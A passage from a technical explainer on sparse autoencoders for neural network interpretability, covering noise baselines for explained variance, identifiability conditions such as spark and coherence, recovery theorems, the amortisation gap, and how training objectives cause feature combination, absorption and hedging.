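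In a round cloud the angle does not depend on the length, so r² cancels and the explained variance is the average of cos² θ. Every angle from −π/8 to π/8 is equally likely. Since cos² θ = 1/2 + (1/2) cos 2θ, and the average of cos 2θ over this range is sin(π/4)/(π/4) = 0.900,

explained variance = 1/2 + (1/2) · sin(π/4)/(π/4) = 0.950.

For m evenly spaced latents, 2π/m replaces π/4.

| Latents | Active | Share of zeros | Explained variance |
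|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 1 | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| 32 | 1 | 96.9% | 99.7% |

Each of the eight latents fires only on inputs from a single 45-degree sector, an eighth of the total. Rotating all eight by 10 degrees would give different latents with the same scores, even though someone inspecting the original eight might well find them convincing.

The scores also don't clearly separate this noise from data with real features. Suppose the layer holds the five features of the pentagon, one active at a time and all equally common and strong, and the ring of eight latents is rotated so that one latent points along feature 1. The nearest latents to the other four features are then 9 or 18 degrees off. The ring still explains 95.2% of the variance, almost the same as on noise, even though it gets only one feature direction right. The correct five-latent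 dictionary would explain 100%, but someone who saw only the 95.2% would not know that a better dictionary existed.

### Why noise becomes harder to fit

This trick gets expensive quickly as dimensions are added. For one latent to come as close to every activation as in the ring of eight, some decoder direction must lie within 22.5 degrees of every possible direction. Each latent then covers a round cap on the surface of the unit sphere. The cap's area is at most (1/2) sin^(d−1)(22.5°) of the whole surface, because the cap fits inside a half-sphere of radius sin 22.5° built on the same rim, and a dome that fits inside another dome on the same base has the smaller area. Covering the sphere therefore takes at least

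2 / sin^(d−1)(22.5°)

latents. This is about 1,700 for d = 8, which is feasible though much larger than Bal's dictionary. For d = 64 it is about 4 × 10²⁶, far beyond anything that could be trained.

The alternative is to use more latents at once. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) examines how well the best possible dictionary can represent arbitrary vectors. When the dimension d is large, and k of the dictionary's m entries are used at once, the error shrinks roughly as m^(−2k/d). Jeong and Kim conclude that every signal is sparse if the dictionary is exponentially large. The exponent depends on k/d, which is the same ratio as L0/d. When this ratio is tiny, adding latents to the dictionary barely reduces the error on noise.

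Gao and colleagues measured this with k = 32. On 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the error was proportional to the number of latents raised to the power −0.04, so doubling the dictionary removed about 3% of the error. On activations from GPT-2 small, which have a similar number of dimensions, the exponent was about −0.26 and doubling removed about 16%. This is good evidence that GPT-2's activations have structure that noise lacks. But on a small layer, a steep improvement by itself is little evidence of structure. In the two-dimensional example, where the data are pure noise, going from 8 latents to 16 removes about three quarters of the error.

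If k grows in proportion to d, noise becomes easy to reconstruct again. For example, an autoencoder for eight-dimensional round noise can have 16 latents, one along each positive and negative axis. With TopK and k = 4, it keeps the four coordinates with the largest absolute values. The other four hold on average only about 10% of the squared length, so the autoencoder explains about 90% of the variance. Adding 112 dead latents gives it the same width, L0 and share of zeros as Bal's best autoencoder, without any training or any features in the data. A trained dictionary that also used those 112 latents could explain more of the variance.

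The same calculation works for any ratio q = L0/d. Let t be the cut-off that a fraction q of standard normal values exceed in absolute value, and let φ be the standard normal density. In a layer with many dimensions, the axis dictionary explains a share q + 2tφ(t) of round noise. This is 93% when q is one half, 65% when q is one fifth, and 25% when q is 1/24, the ratio for k = 32 on GPT-2 small.

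In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 planted features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 67% of the variance at an L0 of 20. They note that people would typically read this as reasonably strong reconstruction, yet those three designs recovered almost none of the features. At the same ratio of L0 to dimensions, one fifth, the axis dictionary explains 65% of the variance of round noise. A sum of about 20 random directions looks much like round noise, so the three autoencoders reconstructed the activations hardly better than a dictionary unrelated to the features would.

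### Using the scores, and controls for them

The scores are reasonable for comparing autoencoders trained on the same activations, with the same width and the same L0. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across widths, since a wider dictionary can more easily reach a low error. Even a matched comparison shows only which autoencoder compresses better. One experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* used synthetic activations with 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 held at 5, an autoencoder built from the correct features had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained one that mixed several features into each latent had an error of 2.73, so choosing the lower error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

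Reconstruction quality also does not reliably predict which dictionary will be useful. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes a dictionary of 8,192 entries that left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained with 32 entries active. When the researchers tested this and other dictionaries by intervening on the model, the results varied widely between dictionaries, and reconstruction quality did not predict which ones would do well.

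Low scores are more informative than high ones. Makelov and colleagues kept their reconstruction test because a dictionary that fails it leaves out something the network needs for the task. Low explained variance at a high L0 suggests a training problem, such as dead latents or a badly chosen penalty.

Whether a score is low or high depends on the layer, so each score needs a control from the same layer. One control is Gaussian noise with the layer's mean and covariance. The experimenter estimates these from the recorded activations, draws the same number of random vectors, and trains the same autoencoder on them with the same width and L0 and several seeds. If the real activations score no higher than the noise, the score is not evidence of features. Noise with equal variance in every direction would be too weak a control for a layer whose activations vary much more in some directions than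 in others. In the 99-to-1 layer, one latent for each direction of the long axis explains 99% of the matched noise's variance, so a score of 99% on the real activations would not be evidence of features.

Gaussian noise has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same mean and covariance. Heap and colleagues suggest that this makes it the hardest input for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct. In their noise control, they replaced the word embeddings in language models with random Gaussian vectors, and explained variance was often far lower than with ordinary text. Those models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The gap may be a few percentage points in two dimensions, and there is no gap in one dimension because two latents can reconstruct every input.

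The other control shuffles each neuron's values across inputs, separately from the other neurons, so each neuron keeps the same values but loses its relation to the others. This suits layers that follow a ReLU, where many values are exactly zero. Gaussian noise has no such zeros, so real activations can score better than noise merely because copying the neurons already gives a sparse code. Shuffled activations keep the zeros, which removes that advantage. The noise and shuffling controls need only the recorded activations, unlike controls that randomise the network or freeze parts of the autoencoder.

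A score above both controls shows that the activations have some structure beyond the covariance and the values of single neurons. That structure could be clusters, a curve or sparse features. Features can also be present when the scores tie. For example, if two independent features each have their own neuron, shuffling leaves the distribution of activations unchanged, so the autoencoder will score the same on the shuffled data.

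## When do the activations determine one set of features?

More than one set of features might account for the structure of a layer's activations, even when the activations score well above both controls. Features are identifiable when the data determine everything about them except their order and scale. The data can never determine order or scale, because renumbering the latents or rescaling them as described earlier leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The pentagon example shows that the activations can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is exactly right.

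### Two features that look like a third

Number the pentagon's directions v₁ to v₅ in order around the circle, so that v₁ and v₃ lie 72 degrees to either side of v₂. If features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, their sideways parts cancel and

v₁ + v₃ = 2 cos(72°) v₂ = 0.618v₂.

A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and the correct five directions sets latent 2 to 0.618 and reconstructs this activation perfectly. But feature 2 is absent from the input, and the latents for the two features that are present are inactive. The training objective does not favor the true code, which has two active latents and an L1 norm of 2, over the false one, which has one active latent and an L1 norm of 0.618.

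The problem also arises when features differ in strength. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 3 has value 0.5, the activation is v₁ + 0.5v₃, which equals 0.5v₁ + 0.309v₂. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so counting latents can't distinguish them, and the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong one (0.809 versus 1.5). When each feature is independently present 5% of the time, about 90% of the non-empty inputs contain a single feature and don't have this problem. About 5% contain exactly two features that are not neighbours, and for all of these the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong code.

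When features 1 and 3 are active together, the autoencoder's latent 2 fires, and the toy network's own output layer makes the same mistake. Both receive the vector 0.618v₂. Before the offset, the output layer's readouts are 0.62 for feature 2, 0.19 for each of features 1 and 3, and −0.5 for each of features 4 and 5. The offset that normally suppresses neighbours also removes the 0.19 readouts, so the network outputs only feature 2, at roughly half strength.

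An experimenter has to decide what "feature 2" means before counting latent 2's activation as an error. The latent is wrong if "feature 2" means a property of the input, but right if it means the variable that later layers receive, because nothing computed from the layer's activation can depend on which features caused it. A better autoencoder can't recover information that the layer has lost. A network with a connection that bypasses the layer might still have that information elsewhere, but the toy model has no such connection.

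### How many features can be active at once

The collision happens because three of the pentagon's directions are linearly dependent, with v₁ − 0.618v₂ + v₃ = 0. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. The pentagon's spark is 3, because any two of its directions are independent and any three vectors in a plane are dependent.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof of why the spark matters. Suppose two codes produce the same activation and each has at most k active latents. Subtracting one code from the other leaves at most 2k nonzero weights, and the directions weighted by them sum to zero. If the spark is above 2k, no set of 2k directions can do this unless all the weights are zero, so the two codes are the same. A code with at most k active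 latents is therefore unique whenever

spark > 2k.

In an overcomplete dictionary, any d + 1 of the directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k is at most d/2. That allows one active feature in a two-dimensional layer and four in an eight-dimensional one, however many directions the dictionary has. The limit does not apply to a dictionary of d or fewer independent directions. For example, two perpendicular features in a plane can both be active, and the code is still unique. Directions drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution reach the maximum spark with probability 1. Bal's best setting, k = 4 on eight dimensions, was at the d/2 limit. The settings k = 6, 9 and 13 were above it, which may have contributed to their poor recovery, though Bal's experiment did not isolate that cause.

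Computing the spark requires searching through sets of directions, which is impractical for a large dictionary but easy for a small one. Confirming that 22 directions in eight dimensions have a spark of 9 means checking that every set of eight is linearly independent. There are 319,770 such sets, and a laptop can test them in seconds. Bal's 128 latents have about 1.4 trillion sets of eight.

The guarantee from a high spark is also fragile, because spark does not account for directions that are nearly the same. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, just as perpendicular ones are, but a tiny error in the activation can change which of the two latents gives the best code. Trained autoencoders nearly always leave some reconstruction error, so the angle between directions matters too.

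### Coherence

The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. It is much easier to compute than the spark, and the standard guarantee is that a code with at most k active latents is unique if

μ(2k − 1) < 1.

Under the same condition, minimising the L1 norm among exact codes finds the unique code. The spark condition alone does not ensure this, so *Complete or Sparse* (2026) also requires the null space property. This property holds when, in every weighted sum of directions that equals zero, the k largest absolute weights sum to less than the rest.

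How low can the coherence be? Lloyd Welch published a lower limit in 1974. For m directions in d dimensions,

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 22 directions in eight dimensions, this gives √(14/168), or 0.289. The guarantee's condition holds for k = 2, where μ(2k − 1) is 0.87, but fails for k = 3, where it is 1.44. So even with the best possible arrangement of Bal's 22 features, the guarantee would cover at most two active features. For 128 directions, the coherence is at least 0.344, so the guarantee covers only one active latent.

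Coherence depends only on the most nearly parallel pair of directions, so a dictionary can fail the coherence test and still have unique codes. For the 22 directions, coherence guarantees unique codes with up to two active features, while the spark may allow four. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, quote a looser rule, μ(k − 1) < 1. The pentagon shows that this rule does not guarantee uniqueness. Its coherence is 0.809, so the rule would allow two active features, but features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activations as feature 2 alone.

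### Opposite directions and non-negative codes

The directions v and −v of an antipodal pair are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the coherence is 1, and neither guarantee covers even one active feature. The guarantees seem too pessimistic here, because an autoencoder can easily decode a feature from the pair when it is the only one active.

The guarantees allow negative activations, but most sparse autoencoders do not. If negative values are allowed, an activation of +1 could mean latent + at 1 or latent − at −1. A ReLU rules out the negative value, which leaves one code with a single active latent. But if the two opposing features have values 1.0 and 0.8, the layer receives 0.2, the same as if only the first were present at 0.2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third feature at 0.5 on its own axis. The recovered values are 0.2 for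 the first feature, 0 for the second and 0.5 for the third, so the strongest feature in the input looks weaker than the third.

Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Sparse Nonnegative Solution of Underdetermined Linear Equations by Linear Programming*, found the exact geometric condition under which minimising the L1 norm recovers every non-negative code with at most k active features. The condition concerns the solid shape whose corners are the origin and the tips of the feature directions. Every set of k tips must form a face of this shape, where a face can be a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional side. Each of these codes then has a smaller total activity, and so a smaller L1 norm, than any other non-negative code for the same activation.

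On the pentagon, each corner is a face, so the activations determine any feature that is active alone. Each edge is also a face, so they determine neighbouring pairs too. The line from v₁ to v₃ cuts through the interior, and features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activations as feature 2 alone. Two antipodal pairs in a plane form a square, where the activations determine neighbouring pairs but not opposite ones.

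In d dimensions, the positive and negative axes give 2d directions, and every set of them without an opposite pair forms a face of their convex hull. A non-negative code can therefore have up to d active latents and still be the only code with the least total activity. That is twice as many active latents as the spark condition could allow for any overcomplete dictionary. But this axis dictionary also reconstructs pure noise, and it determines the best code for each noise vector even though the dictionary has nothing to do with the data.

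*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) removes opposite latents by design. It uses a version of TopK that keeps the k largest activations in absolute value and lets them be negative. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite, which makes the classical theory easier to apply. But on a small layer with true antipodal pairs, two unrelated features share one latent, and only the sign of its activation distinguishes them.

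### From a unique code to a unique dictionary

The results so far assume that the dictionary is known. An autoencoder has to learn it, and a different dictionary might fit the same data with equally sparse codes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) studies the conditions that rule this out.

The argument is simplest when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose the data include each of the m features alone, and a second dictionary of m directions also reconstructs every activation with one latent. Each feature direction must then lie along one of the second dictionary's directions. Two features cannot share one of these directions, because they would then be parallel, which would violate the spark condition. So the second dictionary consists of the original directions, possibly reordered and rescaled. For the pentagon,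 five activations are enough, one for each feature.

With k features active at once, the rival dictionary could in principle mix them. Hillar and Sommer proved that there is a set of

k · C(m, k)²

sparse codes that rules this out for every dictionary with a spark above 2k. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. The activations that these codes produce have only one k-sparse explanation, apart from order and scale.

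For each set of k features, the proof uses k · C(m, k) activations. An alternative dictionary has only C(m, k) sets of k features, so at least k of these activations must use the same alternative set. The original and alternative sets therefore span the same k-dimensional subspace. The overlaps between these subspaces then determine the individual feature directions.

With 22 features and two active at a time, there are C(22, 2) = 231 possible pairs, so the theorem requires 2 × 231² = 106,722 activations. With four active, it requires about 214 million. Random codes require far fewer. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random draws from each set of k features are enough with probability 1, which comes to 693 activations for k = 2 and 36,575 for k = 4. A toy model can easily generate that many, so the number of samples is rarely the obstacle on a small layer.

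The theorem's other assumptions are more demanding. Every combination of k features has to occur. If two features always occur together, the data can determine the plane they span but not the two directions within it. No activation can contain more than k features, but features that occur independently will sometimes exceed that limit. The rival dictionary must also reconstruct the data exactly and have the same number of directions as the original.

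A wrong choice of k can make the true dictionary unstable even when its features are perpendicular. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2013) gives an example in which every activation contains two perpendicular features, each with value +1 or −1, but the code may use only one latent. With latents at the true directions u₁ and u₂, the best latent captures 1 of the activation's squared length of 2. If the second latent tilts slightly from u₂ towards u₁, it captures a little more than 1 when the two signs agree. When they differ, the latent at u₁ still captures 1. The tilt therefore improves the fit on average, so training can move away from the true dictionary. In two dimensions, the improvement can continue until both latents have turned by 45 degrees.

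Most autoencoders also have more latents than there are features, which breaks the assumption about dictionary size. The spare latents can represent combinations of features, so a perfect fit no longer forces the directions to match. Shi and colleagues describe the extra width as a supply of candidate directions, and say it does not establish that any of them are the network's features. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) weakens several of the assumptions, showing that some or all of the original directions can be recoverable from noisy data even if the dictionary is too large or fails the spark condition. This is better support for a wide autoencoder, but only a few of the directions may be recoverable.

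### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The classical results apply to any method that finds an exact sparse code. Since 2025, several papers have examined what a sparse autoencoder can recover, given its architecture and training.

Cui and colleagues analyse an autoencoder without offsets, whose encoder and decoder share weights. They assume independent features and let the probability that each is absent approach 1. In this limit, almost every non-empty input has a single active feature, and they prove that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique apart from order. They conclude that recovery generally fails when the features are less sparse.

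The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, so that one feature never activates another's latent. Neighbours on the pentagon have an inner product of 0.309, so the theorem does not cover the pentagon. The condition is especially restrictive on small layers, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. The limit is four features in two dimensions and 16 in eight, so no arrangement of Bal's 22 features could qualify.

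The identifiability theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows many more features. It assumes that each input contains a bounded number of features, that the features are reasonably strong when present, and that no two occur together too often. For n features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain another must be well below 1/√n. The feature directions must also become nearly perpendicular as the problem grows. Under these conditions, any other valid decomposition must either match the original features or split them into finer parts.

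They also designed a training method that adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it fires, and proved that a simplified version recovers all the features when the directions are random. In a simulation with 256 features, 48 dimensions and three active features per input, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n. This is evidence that the condition reflects a real difficulty and doesn't only make the proof easier.

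On a small layer, the co-occurrence condition is often easier to meet than near-perpendicularity. If Bal's features are independent and each is present 5% of the time, the relevant share is 0.05, well below 1/√22, or 0.21. Near-perpendicularity is harder because the Welch bound approaches 1/√d as the number of features grows, which is 0.35 in eight dimensions and 0.71 in two. The theorem describes large problems in the limit, so it guarantees almost nothing for layers this small.

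Nelson and colleagues use a weaker criterion. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two separate training runs give almost the same dictionary and codes, whether or not these match the network's features. Their theorem requires low reconstruction error, varied combinations of latents, and a dictionary that roughly preserves the length of any code built from the combined active latents of two inputs.

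The pentagon violates this last condition badly when one input activates latent 1 and the other activates latent 3. A code with both latents at 1 has a squared length of 2, but the activation it produces has a squared length of only 0.38. With k = 4, two inputs can involve eight different latents, and the condition requires their directions to be nearly perpendicular. In a dictionary of 128 directions in eight dimensions, a great many sets of eight are not nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues make the condition easier to meet by checking only combinations that occur in the data.

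They also prove that two autoencoders with the same dictionary can produce different codes. In the pentagon example, both could learn the correct five directions, but one could encode v₁ + 0.5v₃ with latents 1 and 3 and the other with latents 1 and 2.

### Why the encoder can miss a unique code

Even when an activation has only one sparse code, the encoder may be too simple to find it. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a one-step encoder, which is much faster. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

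Another example from Cui and colleagues shows the gap in two dimensions. Three features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, v₁ = (0, 1), v₂ = (0.866, −0.5) and v₃ = (−0.866, −0.5). Their values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the activation is (0.173, 0.3). Because the three directions sum to zero, the 0.3 shared by all three values cancels out, and no method can recover it. Subtracting it from each value leaves (0.4, 0.2, 0), the only non-negative code with at most two active latents that reconstructs the activation exactly.

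An encoder that uses the plain feature directions returns (0.3, 0, 0). It misses latent 2 because the contributions of features 1 and 2 cancel in that latent's weighted sum. No single set of weights fixes this for every input. If the activation is (p, q), the correct value of latent 1 is q + p/√3 when latent 2 is also active, and q − p/√3 when latent 3 is also active. A one-step encoder computes only one weighted sum for latent 1, which cannot match both formulas.

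*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves a general version of this limit. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, shows how much recovery is possible, and an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step cannot match it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes this failure to the encoder being too simple. The limit need not matter when features never occur together, as with TopK and k = 1 on the pentagon.

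Nelson and colleagues found evidence that the gap can be large. They built 768-dimensional data from 4,096 planted directions and trained autoencoders that allowed negative activations. They then measured the overlap in active latents between separate runs, dividing the number the runs shared by the number that either run used. The overlap averaged 0.487 with the autoencoders' own encoders. It rose to 0.914 when they kept the same dictionaries but found the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and refits the strengths. With a five-step encoder and a penalty that encouraged well-separated directions, the autoencoders' own codes reached an overlap of 0.997, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001.

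The improvement did not carry over to the language model Pythia-160M, where moving from one step to five reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148 but also reduced the overlap from 0.526 to 0.375. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the larger encoder. Real activations may also lack the exact sparse structure of the synthetic data, in which case there would be no single code for a better encoder to find.

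A better encoder also helps little if the dictionary is wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that autoencoders fell short even where theory guarantees exact recovery, and that a stronger solver with the same learned dictionary did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues found poor dictionaries in a test with 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and five active features. The spark condition holds easily there, but ordinary TopK autoencoders matched the planted directions with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.479. A variant that learned its latents in a fixed order reached 0.814, so the data contained more information than the ordinary version extracted.

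However, this test does not show that training missed a provably unique dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's proof of uniqueness for random codes would require about 450 million activations, and Wang and colleagues used 100,000. Fewer than 450 million may be enough, but without that many, the spark condition guarantees only that each code is unique once the dictionary is known.

On a small layer, an experimenter can separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's by trying every possible set of active latents. With 22 latents and at most four active, there are only 9,108 non-empty sets to try for each activation. A computer can fit the best non-negative strengths for every set and compare the set that reconstructs the activation best with the one the encoder selected. If one set is clearly best and the encoder selected another, the error comes from the encoder. If several sets reconstruct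 the activation equally well, the activation does not determine the code, and a better encoder would not help.

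## How can the training objective shape the features it finds?

Training minimizes a loss, and a dictionary that combines the true features can have a lower loss than one that separates them. Training can therefore lead to the combined dictionary even when the activations determine one set of features. On a two-dimensional layer, both losses are easy to calculate by hand.

### Why a combination costs less

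If two features lie on perpendicular axes and are always active together at the same strength A, the activation is (A, A). With one latent per feature, both latents equal A, so the L1 norm of the code is 2A. A single latent with the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2) reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2·A, which is 29% less. Both reconstructions are exact, so any L1 penalty favours the single latent.

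If the two features always occur together, it is hard to call this a mistake, since the activations all lie on one line and give no evidence of a second feature. The choice matters more when the features sometimes occur alone. A latent on the feature's own axis represents a lone feature with a value of A. A dictionary of diagonals needs two latents at A/√2 each, for a total of √2·A. If a share p of the inputs contain one feature and the rest contain both, the average L1 norm is (2 − p)A for the axes and √2·A for the diagonals. The penalty therefore favours the diagonals when less than 59% of the inputs contain only one feature.

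### An experiment with two hidden dimensions

Demian Till suggested that the L1 penalty would reward a latent for representing a common combination of features, such as "red triangle". Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, testing whether autoencoders learn such combinations.

Their inputs had four features in two sets, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other, like a choice of colour and shape. Each input contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally likely. They trained the toy model to compress these inputs into two dimensions, and it stored each set as an antipodal pair on its own axis. They then trained autoencoders with four latents on the two-dimensional activations, using five penalties from 0.01 to 1 and five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003.

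When the two features in an input always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned combinations. At a penalty of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.0003, all five runs did so, and only one found any true feature. Changing the penalty or learning rate did not reliably help.

The researchers were surprised that the autoencoder learned the combinations more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently. At almost every setting, the four latents pointed along the diagonals. Some runs with a high learning rate and a small penalty found the true features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations.

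Finally, they made 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. The lowest-loss runs then found the true features more often, but not reliably, and the successes followed no clear pattern across penalties and learning rates.

They also tried adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, as Till had proposed, but it didn't help. Four latents along the diagonals are as far apart as four along the axes, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries. Penalising absolute similarities sometimes made matters worse, because two latents could collapse onto one direction and stay there. If the other two latents are perpendicular to that direction, a collapsed latent's absolute similarities to the other three add up to 1. Rotating it away from that direction raises the sum, which reaches 2.12 at 45 degrees.

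### What the objections leave standing

One commenter on the post pointed out that the autoencoder receives only points in a plane, not the toy model's inputs, and that these points don't indicate which axes the experimenters had in mind. Four antipodal directions that describe the plane equally well might therefore count as a success. Another commenter thought the problem was worse because the data favoured diagonal latents. With equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal of a square, and the commenter explained that placing latents along the diagonals reduces the penalty from 2A to √2·A.

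Anders agreed about the equal-strength data. He wrote that the true features in those data were not the ones he had intended, so the autoencoder "isn't really learning 'composed features'". He had not realised that the diagonals were also favoured when strengths were independent, and he came to doubt that using two sets of features was the best way to study the question.

The concession rules out the equal-strength result, but the objections are weaker against the other two. With independent strengths, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the feature axes. Positions along the two axes are statistically independent, but positions along the two diagonals are not, since a point at the far end of one diagonal must be at the middle of the other. The data therefore contain information about the axes, and independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically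 independent directions, could find them.

The L1 penalty doesn't depend on that evidence. If the strengths are a and b, the axes give an L1 norm of a + b and the diagonals give √2 times the larger of the two. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and 0.943, so the penalty is about 6% lower for the diagonals, which explains the preference for them. The commenter instead attributed the preference to the diagonals being the data's principal components, but that can't be right, because in both data sets the variance is the same in every direction.

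For the data with 75% single-feature inputs, the same calculation instead favours the true features. The average L1 norm is 0.625 for the axes, 18% lower than the 0.766 for the diagonals. With independent strengths, the axes have the lower norm once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The failures on the 75% data are therefore better evidence that training got stuck than that the objective favours combinations. Till noted in the comments that many of the equal-strength runs had not found the best solution for their own objective, perhaps because the layer was so small. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often.

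The experiment supports a narrower claim than the post's title suggests. Combinations can score better on the objective even when the data contain evidence of the separate features, but in this experiment the advantage was small, and a moderate share of single-feature inputs reversed it. The two-by-two design is also unusual in having as many pairs as features. With five colours and three shapes there are eight features but 15 pairs, so a dictionary of eight latents can't give every pair its own latent. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features as the sets grew, but did not test this.

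### Feature absorption

Combinations are harder to avoid when one feature implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the example of the word "short", which starts with S, so whenever a language model represents "short" it should also represent "starts with S". The general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child.

Suppose the parent feature, "starts with S", has direction (1, 0) in a two-dimensional layer, and the child feature, "short", has direction (0, 1). The word "sun" gives the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder can code these activations with one latent for each feature. Alternatively, it can give the "short" latent the diagonal direction, which includes the parent's part, and switch off the "starts with S" latent whenever "short" is present.

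| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate features | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only ("sun") | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child ("short") | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both codes reconstruct every activation exactly, and a one-step encoder can produce either. To produce the absorbed code, the parent latent, "starts with S", needs encoder weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The absorbed code has lower L0 and L1 norms, but its parent latent misses a fifth of the inputs that start with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

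To prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty, they gradually add the parent's direction to the child's latent and show that the penalty falls at every step. They let the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent, which the usual unit-length rule forbids, but the conclusion still holds under that rule. On "short", total activity then falls from 2 to √2, the same 29% saving as before.

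The frequencies in the table come from their toy experiment, which had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed code for those two and still recovered the other two. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired weakly alongside the child, at 0.22 for a parent of strength 1.00, but did not fire when the parent's strength was 0.75.

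Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In one trained on Gemma-2-2B, a latent that fires on most words starting with S did not fire on "short", and a latent specific to "short" fired instead. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the absorbed direction had supplied the first-letter information. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

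Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same word for a different outcome, in which one parent latent replaces all the child latents. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. When k children are active, separate latents have no error and cost λk under a penalty on the number of active latents. One parent latent costs λ but loses the children's individual parts, for an error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

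λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With one active child there is no threshold, because the child's latent alone reconstructs the input without error. The formula matched all 30 simulated settings to within 15%, but that check compared the two codes' losses directly, without any training. Trained TopK autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and the other four kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children. So a strong sparsity penalty can remove the children from the dictionary, and a weaker one can leave gaps in the parent.

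### Too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If the dictionary is too narrow for that, the reconstruction error alone can produce latents that mix features, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

The same parent and child, at the same frequencies, can also be encoded with a single latent. If the latent points along the parent, it misses the child on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.038, because the improvement when both are present outweighs the small errors added when the parent is alone. The latent's child component is then 0.24 times its parent component, which agrees with the ratio of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues measured in a trained autoencoder with these frequencies.

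Hedging can occur without a hierarchy between features. In experiments with two features and one latent, a positive correlation between the features added some of the missing feature to the latent, and a negative correlation subtracted some. When the features were independent, the latent contained none of the missing feature, and the decoder's offset supplied that feature's average instead. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing when the correlation was weak and positive, but had no effect when the correlation was negative or the features were parent and child. In the parent-and-child case, the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as an unmixed one, so the penalty has no extra firing to discourage.

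With enough latents, the autoencoder learned the correlated features correctly, but a parent and child feature would then be vulnerable to absorption. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces hedging and increases absorption. If a layer holds only a few dozen features, researchers can easily make the dictionary wide enough to avoid this kind of hedging. Most language-model autoencoders probably can't avoid it. Chanin and colleagues still detected hedging in dictionaries with 65,536 latents.

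### What the wrong L0 does

A dictionary with enough latents can still have too few of them active at once. Suppose 40% of inputs contain feature 1 alone, 40% contain both features and 20% contain neither, all at strength 1. The true L0 is 1.2, but TopK with k = 1 allows only one active latent. The correct dictionary loses a feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that tilting latent 1 towards feature 2 can lower the error to 0.154.

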